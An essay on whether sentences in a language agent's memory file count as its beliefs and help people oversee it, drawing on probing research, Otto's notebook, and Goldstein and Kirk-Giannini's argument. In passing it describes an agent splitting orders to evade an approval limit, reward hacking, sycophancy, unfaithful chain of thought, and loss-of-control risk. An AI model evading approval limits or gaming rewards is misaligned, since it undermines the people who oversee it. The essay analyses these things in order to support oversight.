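# Natural language as a store of beliefs for AI systems, and what it gives to oversight

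## Weights, activations and text: where a model's beliefs could be

An AI system that acts in the world needs some record of how the world is. Its belief store is the part of the system that holds what it takes to be true and that it uses to choose actions. In most systems built on neural networks, this record consists of numbers that nobody can read like a page of text. A language agent is a program that instead keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences, and repeatedly calls a large language model to update them and choose actions. Some philosophers and engineers argue that people can inspect such a program in a way they cannot inspect a bare neural network. The strength of that argument depends partly on where the system holds the information, which could be in the model's weights, its activations, or text.

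### How a language model produces text

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believe" and "able" (an example from *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25*, 2025). As a rule of thumb, a token is roughly four characters of English (*LLMs in Qualitative Research*, 2026). Each model has a fixed dictionary of tokens, and the one for Meta's Llama 3 has 128 thousand entries (*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, 2025).

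For every token in the dictionary, the model computes a probability:

P(next token | text so far, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. In pre-training, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as taking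 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After training, the weights stay fixed, so a conversation with the model does not change them.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Each layer combines the previous layer's output with its own weights and passes the result on. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention mechanism lets the computation at each token draw on earlier tokens. For each token, the model computes vectors called keys and values and caches them for use with later tokens. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) treats this cache as a memory in its own right, since a model can answer a question about a document it has just processed without any change to its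 weights.

The text that a model can take into account at one time is its context, and the maximum length is its context window. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer, and models recall details inside it less accurately as it fills, a problem that engineers call context rot.

A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. To make it useful, developers put it through post-training, which includes further training on chosen examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Either way, what the model learns is stored in its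 weights, with no written record.

Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. One model immediately answers "sugar cube" and then fits each line of the riddle to that answer. The other writes out several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compares them with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. Each step can affect the answer because it becomes part of the context for every later token. But the steps may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, since a model can also write a fluent explanation for an answer it has already given, as the first model did with "sugar cube".

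### From model to agent

A model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, often called scaffolding, that calls the model in a loop. The program assembles a context and runs the model. If the output contains a request to use a tool, such as a web search or an order form, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. The loop continues until the task is finished or the program stops it.

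Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write one step of the loop as a formula:

aₜ ~ π_θ(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), with mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

The policy π, which is the model with its weights θ, produces the action aₜ from a fixed instruction I, the agent's current observation oₜ, and mₜ, the text the program has fetched from the memory M. The difference between M and mₜ matters because a sentence can stay in the memory for months without affecting a decision if the program does not fetch it.

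The simplest form of M is a memory file, a document outside the context window that the agent can read and add to. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial for developers, builds an agent that reads eight reviews of organisms used in ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in total. The program can make room in the context window by replacing the conversation with a summary, or by clearing old tool results that the agent could fetch again. Neither method carries information into a new session, so the agent also writes notes to files. A second session can then build on a finding from the first, such as that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, at four to six months.

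With Anthropic's memory tool for its Claude models, the model only requests changes to the memory files. The customer's software makes the changes, and the customer decides where the files are stored and for how long. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, uses both files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself.

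Suppose a laboratory uses an agent of this kind to buy supplies, with tools for looking up prices and placing orders. Its memory file is a page of notes that includes the line "Supplier B's last two deliveries were late". On Monday a researcher asks the agent for an enzyme for an experiment on Thursday. The program loads the standing instructions, the request and the memory file into the context. The model looks up prices and finds that Supplier B is ten per cent cheaper than Supplier A. The model then writes a few lines of reasoning and orders from A.

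The file supplied one fact, the two late deliveries. The model could hardly have got it elsewhere, since the deliveries happened after its training and nobody published them. Almost everything else behind the decision came from the weights: that late reagents can spoil an experiment, that samples prepared for Thursday may not keep until Monday, that a supplier with two recent delays is more likely than others to be late again, and that most laboratories would pay ten per cent more to avoid losing a week's work. A manager who reads the file sees the late deliveries but none of this, and has to guess the rule that led from them to the order. The same line might lead a model with other weights to order from B a day earlier, or to write B a letter of complaint.

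The line can also go out of date. If Supplier B's next delivery is on time and nobody updates the notes, the words "last two" become false. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any outward sign, because it still looks relevant to the question. The agent would keep finding the stale line whenever it considered Supplier B.

### Reading, editing and lasting

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent memory by where it is stored. "Parametric" memory is in the model's weights, "latent" memory is in activations and other internal states, and "token-level" memory is in discrete units outside the model, most often text.

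| | Weights | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the purchasing agent | Late reagents can spoil an experiment | The model's processing of today's request, prices and notes | "Supplier B's last two deliveries were late" |
| Who can read it | Those who hold the weights can see the numbers, but not read facts off them | Those who run the model, and only with special methods | Anyone with access to the file |
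| Who can edit it | Developers, by more training; researchers, by targeted edits that may have side effects | Those who run the model | Staff, developers, and the agent itself |
| How long it lasts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Usually until the session ends | Until someone deletes or overwrites it |

The weights hold by far the most information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much by training small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model must have stored whatever it can predict about them. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights). *Physics of Language Models* (2024) counts only facts of the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C." that a model can use afterwards, and arrives at 2 bits per parameter. Even at that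 lower rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or roughly half a million pages of notes.

These are upper limits, and they are little help in working out which facts a given model has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much lower estimate of capacity by Lu and colleagues (2024), who estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata.

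The weights cannot be a copy of the training text either. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size (their own models were smaller), the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in two thousand. Text cannot be compressed that much. In their experiments on real text, models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to learn general patterns instead. The connection between late reagents and spoiled experiments is probably not stored in the weights as a sentence, and an inspector would not know what to look for.

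Editing is correspondingly hard. Hu and colleagues point out that new training is expensive and tends to damage what the model had learned before. Other methods locate and change a single fact in the weights, but researchers then have to test whether related knowledge also changed. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such changes ripple effects. A gentler option is to train a small set of additional weights that developers can later remove. Many customers can do none of this, because the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. A laboratory that rents such a model sees only its inputs and outputs.

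Activations hold the information a model is using as it makes a decision. When the agent weighs ten per cent against the risk of a delay, the comparison takes place in activations, whatever the notes or the chain of thought contain. Activations are the shortest-lived of the three. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for a new agent design, describes such internal states as efficient but typically lost when a session ends, though some research systems save them for later use. Hu and colleagues count the low readability of these states as an advantage because it protects private data, but it is the main drawback for anyone trying to supervise the agent.

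Text does best on all three counts. People can read it without special training, correct it with an ordinary editor, and keep it as long as they like. Hu and colleagues recommend it for legal, compliance and other high-stakes work because, they argue, people can trace a decision back to particular entries in memory. People can identify the entries, but it is less clear that they can trace the decision, because tracing an order back to the line about Supplier B assumes that the line made a difference. A sentence in the file affects an order only if the program fetches it, the model turns it into activations, and the weights let those activations influence the output. Only the first of these steps is readable. Most commercial systems also combine all three forms of memory, as *MAPLE* notes, so a readable file is normally one part of an agent whose other parts are opaque.

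### Oversight

Oversight here means detecting, predicting and correcting what a system does. The laboratory's manager might want to detect that the agent is splitting large orders to stay under the approval limit, predict which supplier it will use next month, or correct its view of Supplier B after an apology and a run of on-time deliveries. The memory file looks well suited to correction, because the manager can rewrite one line. It may help with prediction. It could be useless for detecting the split orders, because a habit the model picked up in reinforcement learning can affect its orders without appearing in any note.

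Even the easy case rests on assumptions that someone has to check. Rewriting the line corrects the agent only if the agent's orders depend on it and the manager and the model take the words in the same sense. A more basic doubt is whether the agent believes the line or merely has it on file. Whether sentences can serve as an AI system's store of beliefs in a way that lets people detect, predict and correct what the system does depends on when a written sentence counts as a belief of the system, whether such sentences govern its behaviour, whether its stated reasoning matches what actually produced its answers, and whether the people who read all this understand it correctly.

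## What counts as a belief, and when a written sentence is one

The purchasing agent has stored the line "Supplier B's last two deliveries were late". Whether it believes the line depends on what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet before anyone treats it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and the more fully a representation meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief.

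The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein had activations in mind. They want to find a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses that tag in computing its output. Researchers look for the tag with a probe, a small separate model that receives only the activations, not the sentence, and predicts from them whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein did not apply their conditions to text in a file, but the conditions could also be applied there.

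### The four conditions

Accuracy requires that what the probe decodes is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If the model has degrees of confidence, these should do well under a rule such as the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (1 − x)² for assigning probability x to something that turns out true and x² if it turns out false. True beliefs should help to explain why a model succeeds. If the tag is mostly wrong and the model does well anyway, something else explains its success. To test activations, researchers need settled facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" and cannot use contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". To test the purchasing agent's file, a manager needs the delivery records. The condition applies to the store in general and not to every entry, so a stale line about Supplier B can still be a belief even though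 it is false.

Coherence requires consistency: the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and the decoded value should stay the same when the sentence is rephrased, as when "The cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "The dog is to the left of the cup." It also requires what Herrmann and Levinstein call richness. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins the two. A file of notes by itself meets these requirements poorly. One line can record two late deliveries by Supplier B while another describes the supplier as punctual, and the file leaves out most of what its entries imply. The model has to detect the conflict and draw the inferences when it reads the file, so any coherence belongs to the file and the model together.

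Uniformity requires that the same decoding scheme work across subjects. Ideally, the space of activations would contain a single direction with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other, whether the sentences were about cities or plants. A direction that reversed with the topic would count as a different scheme. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition for practical reasons. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every topic, it might have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them in a new area. Text meets the condition almost automatically because the scheme is English, and a manager who can read the line about Supplier B can read one about freezer temperatures. But a sentence alone does not show the agent's attitude to it. "Supplier B's new depot will end the delays" could be something the agent takes to be true or a note of what a salesman claimed.

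Use requires that the model tend to draw on the representation as a belief when it determines its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The matching test for the file is to reverse the line about late deliveries and see whether the agent switches to Supplier B. Researchers have begun to run such tests on agents' stored memories. Use is harder to establish for activations because nobody understands a model's overall algorithm. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two models' outputs would look quite different.

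The four conditions concern a single moment, but people also expect beliefs to last and to change for good reasons. Under the standard Bayesian rule, someone with probabilities P₀ who learns E and nothing stronger should adopt P₁ = P₀(· | E), the old probabilities conditional on E. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether an AI system's beliefs must follow any such rule, but they expect the issue to matter more for models with persistent memory. The purchasing agent has such a memory, and a line in it that stayed the same after an on-time delivery would break the rule.

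### Otto's notebook

The idea that a written sentence can be a belief is older than language models. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compared two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook in which he writes what he learns. He looks up the address in it and sets off too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

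Clark and Chalmers count only some of what a person has in writing as belief. Otto's notebook entries qualify because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and endorses it automatically when he reads it. He also wrote the entries down because he consciously endorsed them at the time, though Clark and Chalmers consider it debatable whether belief requires this.

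The purchasing agent closely resembles Otto as long as its program loads the entire file for every order. The resemblance weakens if the file grows to two thousand entries and the program fetches only the ten that best match the request. When a request names an enzyme but no supplier, the program may fetch notes on storage and miss the line about B's late deliveries, and the agent then orders from B as if that line did not exist. It is hard to argue that the agent believed B delivered late when it placed that order. Inga forgets things too, so an occasional miss does little to weaken the case for calling the line a belief. But a line that the program fetches for only one relevant order in five is more like a reference book that Otto owns and rarely opens. To know what the agent believes, a manager needs to know the retrieval rule as well as what the file contains.

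Trust can also fail, since a developer might train a model to be suspicious of stored text, which an outsider could have planted. Such a model would not endorse a line automatically. Requiring past endorsement would rule out any line that the manager typed in overnight. That seems too strict for an agent that will act on the line the next morning exactly as it acts on its own notes.

The comparison is limited, though, because Otto has plenty of beliefs before he opens the notebook, and it is still disputed whether the purchasing agent has any beliefs that a file could add to.

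### Dennett's chess program

Daniel Dennett's best-known example on this subject is a belief that isn't stored as a sentence. In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1978), he recalls a chess programmer criticizing a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful because an opponent who takes it seriously can expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contains no sentence with that meaning, or anything roughly equivalent to one. The habit arises from the interaction of many other rules and calculations.

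Dennett was criticising Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking takes place in an inner language. In the lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig describes beliefs in Fodor's theory as separate items, stored in a "belief box", that help to cause thought. A language agent's memory file looks like a belief box in plain English. Dennett's example is a warning that a system with such a box can have beliefs that are not in it.

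For Dennett, attributing a belief to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. If the purchasing agent splits large orders to stay under the approval limit, "It thinks approval is an obstacle to avoid" would predict its behaviour well, even if a search of the file and the weights found no such sentence. To discover this, a manager would have to notice the pattern in the orders. By the same test, a line in the file is a poor candidate for a belief if the program hardly ever fetches it, because it does little to help predict what the agent does.

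This fits awkwardly with the four conditions, which require a representation that someone can locate. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require this, but they defend the requirement on practical grounds. Researchers can observe a lifetime of human behaviour but have very limited access to the brain. With a language model, they see little behaviour beyond text but can inspect all of its numbers. The argument is weaker for agents. After six months of orders, the purchasing agent has left a substantial record of behaviour that anyone with access to the accounts can study.

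### Caution about the word "believes"

Some researchers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which other words. Wikipedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but someone who said Wikipedia "knew" this would be speaking figuratively, and Shanahan thinks the same is true of the model. In his view, belief in the full sense requires the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, which the people asking the questions have and the bare model lacks.

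Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give what is in effect a functionalist reply. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the job it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Levinstein and Herrmann object that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it is for. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. A model trained to predict text could likewise come to distinguish true sentences from false ones because doing so improves its predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of research on models' internal workings, supports this reply, citing the sophisticated mechanisms found in models trained on this simple objective.

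The functionalists have the stronger argument, but it only shows that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking the truth brings no advantage in some environments, so whether a particular model does it is largely an empirical question. The functionalists also only partly answer Shanahan's further worry that a model may have no picture of the world for its internal states to be true of. But his argument concerns the bare model. The purchasing agent receives delivery notices that can contradict its notes, which gives it some evidence about whether the notes are true.

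In 2025 David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers behind Otto's notebook, proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems through their propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true, or giving it a 70 per cent probability. Tsvetkov explains in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* that the approach is attractive because a proposition such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" expresses the information in a network's states more intuitively than a description of weights and circuits. One of Chalmers's aims is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. The file a language agent keeps for itself resembles a thought log, with the large difference that it omits whatever the agent didn't write down.

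In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that current probes can identify which attitude a system has. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one thinks it true. The purchasing agent might accept that Supplier B will be late, as a cautious planning assumption, without believing it. Acceptances guide action, can cover many subjects and have to cohere to some degree, so they would pass much the same tests as beliefs. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant between contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. A manager could test for this by asking the agent to estimate Supplier B's next delivery date when nothing depends on the answer. If the agent expects the delivery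 to be on time, it probably avoided B as a precaution.

### Early truth probes and why they failed

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on roughly 6,000 labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data. The probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters, and their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

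Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements. The probes had scored 81 to 83 per cent on a set of scientific facts, but on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes' accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

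The probes had apparently picked up a property that coincides with truth in the training sentences, such as being true and containing no negation. Researchers can fix that problem with better data. Other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners", are harder to exclude because they match the truth labels in almost any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence.

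Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalises the probe when its two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the right-hand term stops it from answering 0.5 to everything. In effect, the formula turns part of the coherence condition into a training target. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many datasets. But in Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes came close to a perfect score on the formula while classifying only 50 to 57 per cent of statements correctly. At the model's last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. They had learned to detect negation,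 which satisfies the formula as well as detecting truth does.

Even an accurate probe could miss what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever he tells her, but he does not believe her predictions or invest by them. A probe could likewise extract true answers from a model's activations that the model neither believes nor uses, so we need to test whether the model uses the answers as well as whether they are accurate.

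### Newer evidence

Later probes did better. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models separate true statements from false ones along fairly simple directions. Herrmann and Levinstein note, however, that the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities. Bürger and colleagues, whose work Friedman and Duede review, found one general direction for truth and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The early failures also changed how researchers test probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites them as a reason to prioritize performance on data unlike the training data.

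In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They applied linear probes to the residual stream (the running total of activations to which each layer adds its results) and to individual attention heads (the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens). Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting the activations along a direction found by a probe, known as steering, reliably changed the models' behaviour, as the use condition requires. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly encouraging for individual heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that these states would count as beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

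Moderate coherence is a weakness if the aim is to rely on a belief in new circumstances. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that a model can answer a factual question the same way every time and still change its answer when the surrounding text mildly interferes. Answers held up better when the model was also consistent on related facts, so asking the same question repeatedly is a poor test of belief.

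Evidence is mixed on whether models use the internal states that can be decoded from them. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along a truth direction switched the models' "true" and "false" labels in almost all cases, with Qwen as the main exception. Those results come from the layer and steering strength that switched the most labels, and producing a truth label is a narrow task. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) compared the stage at which a model assesses a problem with the stage at which it solves it. Steering along the "belief axis" of the assessment left the final solutions unchanged, which suggests that a state can be easy to decode and still have no detectable effect on the model's later work.

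Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied the causal role of internal beliefs in more detail, as part of a test for one proposed indicator of consciousness. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. By a belief they mean a representation, such as that of Paris or New York, that emerges while the model works on a question. To measure its strength, they inserted activations from many layers and steps into a separate run of the same model, which then described them in words, and counted how often the name appeared:

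dominance of b = (layer and step positions where b appears) / (all positions examined)

The balance is the true answer's dominance minus the false answer's, so it is positive when the true answer dominates. It was measured on 300 factual questions for each model, under several kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Median balance, Gemma | Median balance, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
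| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |

A neutral mention lowered the balance slightly, while a flat assertion such as "George Auriol worked in London" lowered it a lot. This suggests that the measure captures more than which names appear in the prompt. It may still not capture belief in the ordinary sense, since a strong representation of Paris is not the same as a judgement that Auriol worked there.

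To test for causation, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the representation of the answer the model had not chosen, at intervals during its reasoning but not at the final answer. They used 100 examples from each of two tasks, factual questions and ambiguous pronouns, and counted a success when the model's relative preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction, whether or not its final answer changed. They succeeded in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that these internal states influence decisions, but much weaker evidence that anyone could control decisions through them.

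### When the file and the model disagree

The questions with a false assertion show on a small scale what can happen when an agent reads its notes. A sentence in the context supports one answer, and the weights support another. Gemma's internal balance typically shifted toward the sentence's answer, while Llama's typically stayed with what it had learned in training.

Suppose a colleague mistakenly adds "Enzyme K keeps for a week at room temperature" to the purchasing agent's file, but the model has learned in training that such enzymes spoil within a day. A model with Gemma's tendencies might order a week's supply and have it stored at room temperature. A model with Llama's might keep ordering small refrigerated batches, so that the line stays readable in the file but has no effect on the orders. If this second model loads the line for every order and repeats it when asked about storage,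 there is some case for calling the line its belief, much as the address in the notebook is Otto's. Under the use condition, there is a stronger case for the internal state, because the orders follow it.

The written belief and the internal one may both be the agent's real beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a mind can be fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. An agent could, for example, follow its file for routine orders and its training for unusual ones. Whether or not both count as real beliefs, they can disagree, and a manager who reads only the file will miss the internal one. The study of Llama and Gemma does not show how often this happens, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the comparison between internal beliefs and the model's generated text to future work.

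## The argument that agents with written beliefs and goals can be inspected

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that reading a language agent's file would reveal what matters most, which is what the agent is trying to do. They think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent that can make and effectively pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals, and they worry that people might lose control of such a system, which might then permanently disempower humanity. They argue that this outcome is much less likely if AGI takes the form of a language agent, because people could give it goals in English and read its plans.

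In numbered form, the part of the argument that concerns inspection runs as follows:

1. A language agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences.
2. The agent's program fixes what each sentence does, for example whether it works as a goal or as a record of something observed.
3. People can read the sentences.
4. The language model inside the agent has nowhere else to keep a long-term plan.
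5. So people can find out what the agent is aiming at by reading what it has stored.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need to claim that the agent behaves as though it believes and wants things, not that it really does, so they can stay out of the dispute over whether "belief" is the right word. Their argument also requires the stored sentences to drive the agent's behaviour, which is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition.

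### How the Smallville agents work

Their main example is a group of agents that Park, O'Brien and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). The agents live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. It perceives the town through written descriptions and acts by writing down what it does. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo.

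The program records everything an agent observes as sentences in a long list, the memory stream. The list soon outgrows the context window, and irrelevant memories can distract the model, so the program has to select. It asks the model to rate the importance of each memory as a whole number. Eating breakfast in one's room gets a low rating, while breaking up with a partner gets a high one. When the agent needs to decide something, the program gives every memory a score:

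score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

The program first rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The α values set how much each quantity counts. Suppose all three α values are 1 and an agent runs into a former partner. This morning's breakfast might get 1 for recency and 0 for importance and relevance, for a total of 1. A breakup three months ago might get 0 for recency and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 2. The program then passes the breakup to the model ahead of the breakfast.

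At intervals the program also has the model reflect, which means drawing general conclusions from the agent's memories, such as what the agent values or how it gets on with a neighbour. The program stores these conclusions in the same memory stream and can retrieve them later, just like observations. Every day the model writes a plan from the previous day's important memories. According to *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023), the model starts with a coarse plan and refines it, using summaries of the agent and of what the agent has observed. The plan also goes into the stream, and the model can revise it during the day.

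One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening everyone in town was talking about his chances. Anyone who opened his memory stream at noon could have read his plan for the day and a record of his conversations so far.

But even in this simple design, the model makes judgements that the stream does not explain. It rates the breakup above the breakfast, draws some conclusions rather than others, and works out how to win votes. The program guarantees that a high-scoring memory reaches the model, but does not determine what the model does with it. So the claim that the program fixes what each sentence does holds for the sentence's route through the agent, but only partly for its effect.

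### Goals in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that written goals are easier to get right than goals an AI system acquires through training. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. This is reward misspecification, in which the formula that scores the agent's behaviour does not match what its designers want. They argue that a language agent would avoid this problem because someone could write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and the model would not treat flipping a brick as stacking it.

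Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which the scoring formula is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys for their own sake. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem. Its training had left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. With a language agent, the designers could simply say which one they meant.

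This is convincing about instructions, but two of the paper's own examples of bad training are language models. Perez and colleagues found that models trained on human approval tend to give different answers depending on what they expect the user to think. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful whether or not the help was harmful. A language agent contains a model of this kind. Writing the agent's goal in English removes the need for a scoring formula for its task, but a scoring formula still shaped the model that reads the goal. If the purchasing agent's model has learned to please whoever is asking, "Use the most reliable supplier" could in practice lead it to the supplier that the researcher seems to favour, and reading the instruction in the file would not reveal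 this.

### Personal and subpersonal processes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that much of what produces a plan is hidden in the network. They respond by distinguishing personal from subpersonal processes. A colleague who says she took the train to avoid the traffic explains her choice at the personal level, by what she wanted and believed. Her neural activity is subpersonal, and nobody has to understand it to understand why she took the train. In a language agent, the stored beliefs, desires and plans belong to the personal level, and the model's computations belong to the subpersonal level.

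They concede that language agents may bring little progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. They think oversight can work without solving that problem, much as it does with people. Investigators detect hiring discrimination and police misuse of force partly by asking those involved to explain their actions. An AI that copied a human brain neuron by neuron would be explainable in the same way, but it would be extremely hard to build. A language agent instead copies folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

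The comparison with people is fair, but it supports less than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need. When an employer explains why it turned down each applicant, an investigator also looks at who got the jobs. Friedman and Duede agree that methods for looking inside a network are too fragile to settle what a model believes, but they conclude that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour.

People can also fill in much of what a colleague leaves unsaid, because they share her background. Models pick up much of that background from human writing, which is why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect them to have common sense. But reinforcement learning can add habits that no human colleague has, and someone reading the model's written beliefs has no reason to suspect those habits.

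Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make one testable claim here. They suggest asking GPT-4 to list the pros and cons of a plan, and they predict that the list would reliably match how GPT-4 would change the plan if circumstances were different. If "Supplier A delivers on time" is on the list, news that A has started delivering late should change the plan. The prediction is reasonable, but they report no experiment to support it.

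### Sentences that mean the opposite

When the argument appeared online, one reader objected that English words in a file need not have their English meaning. In the reader's example, a programmer modifies BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a queue of tasks, so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again on retrieval. Given the task "Write a poem about existential risk", the agent stores "Do not write a poem about existential risk", then later reverses the sentence and writes the poem. Anyone who took the stored sentence literally would think the agent planned not to write the poem.

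The two philosophers replied that stored sentences do not have to keep their ordinary meanings. They said that someone can use any particular language agent's design to work out a translation of what each sentence means for that agent, and that this is enough to make the agent interpretable.

The reply works for the altered BabyAGI, because a programmer can read the few lines of code that do the reversing. But it weakens the claim that people can read the sentences, because the manager now needs to understand the program as well as the file. "Can work out" must also mean "can work out with reasonable effort". Otherwise a bare neural network would pass the test, since its weights and program together determine everything it does.

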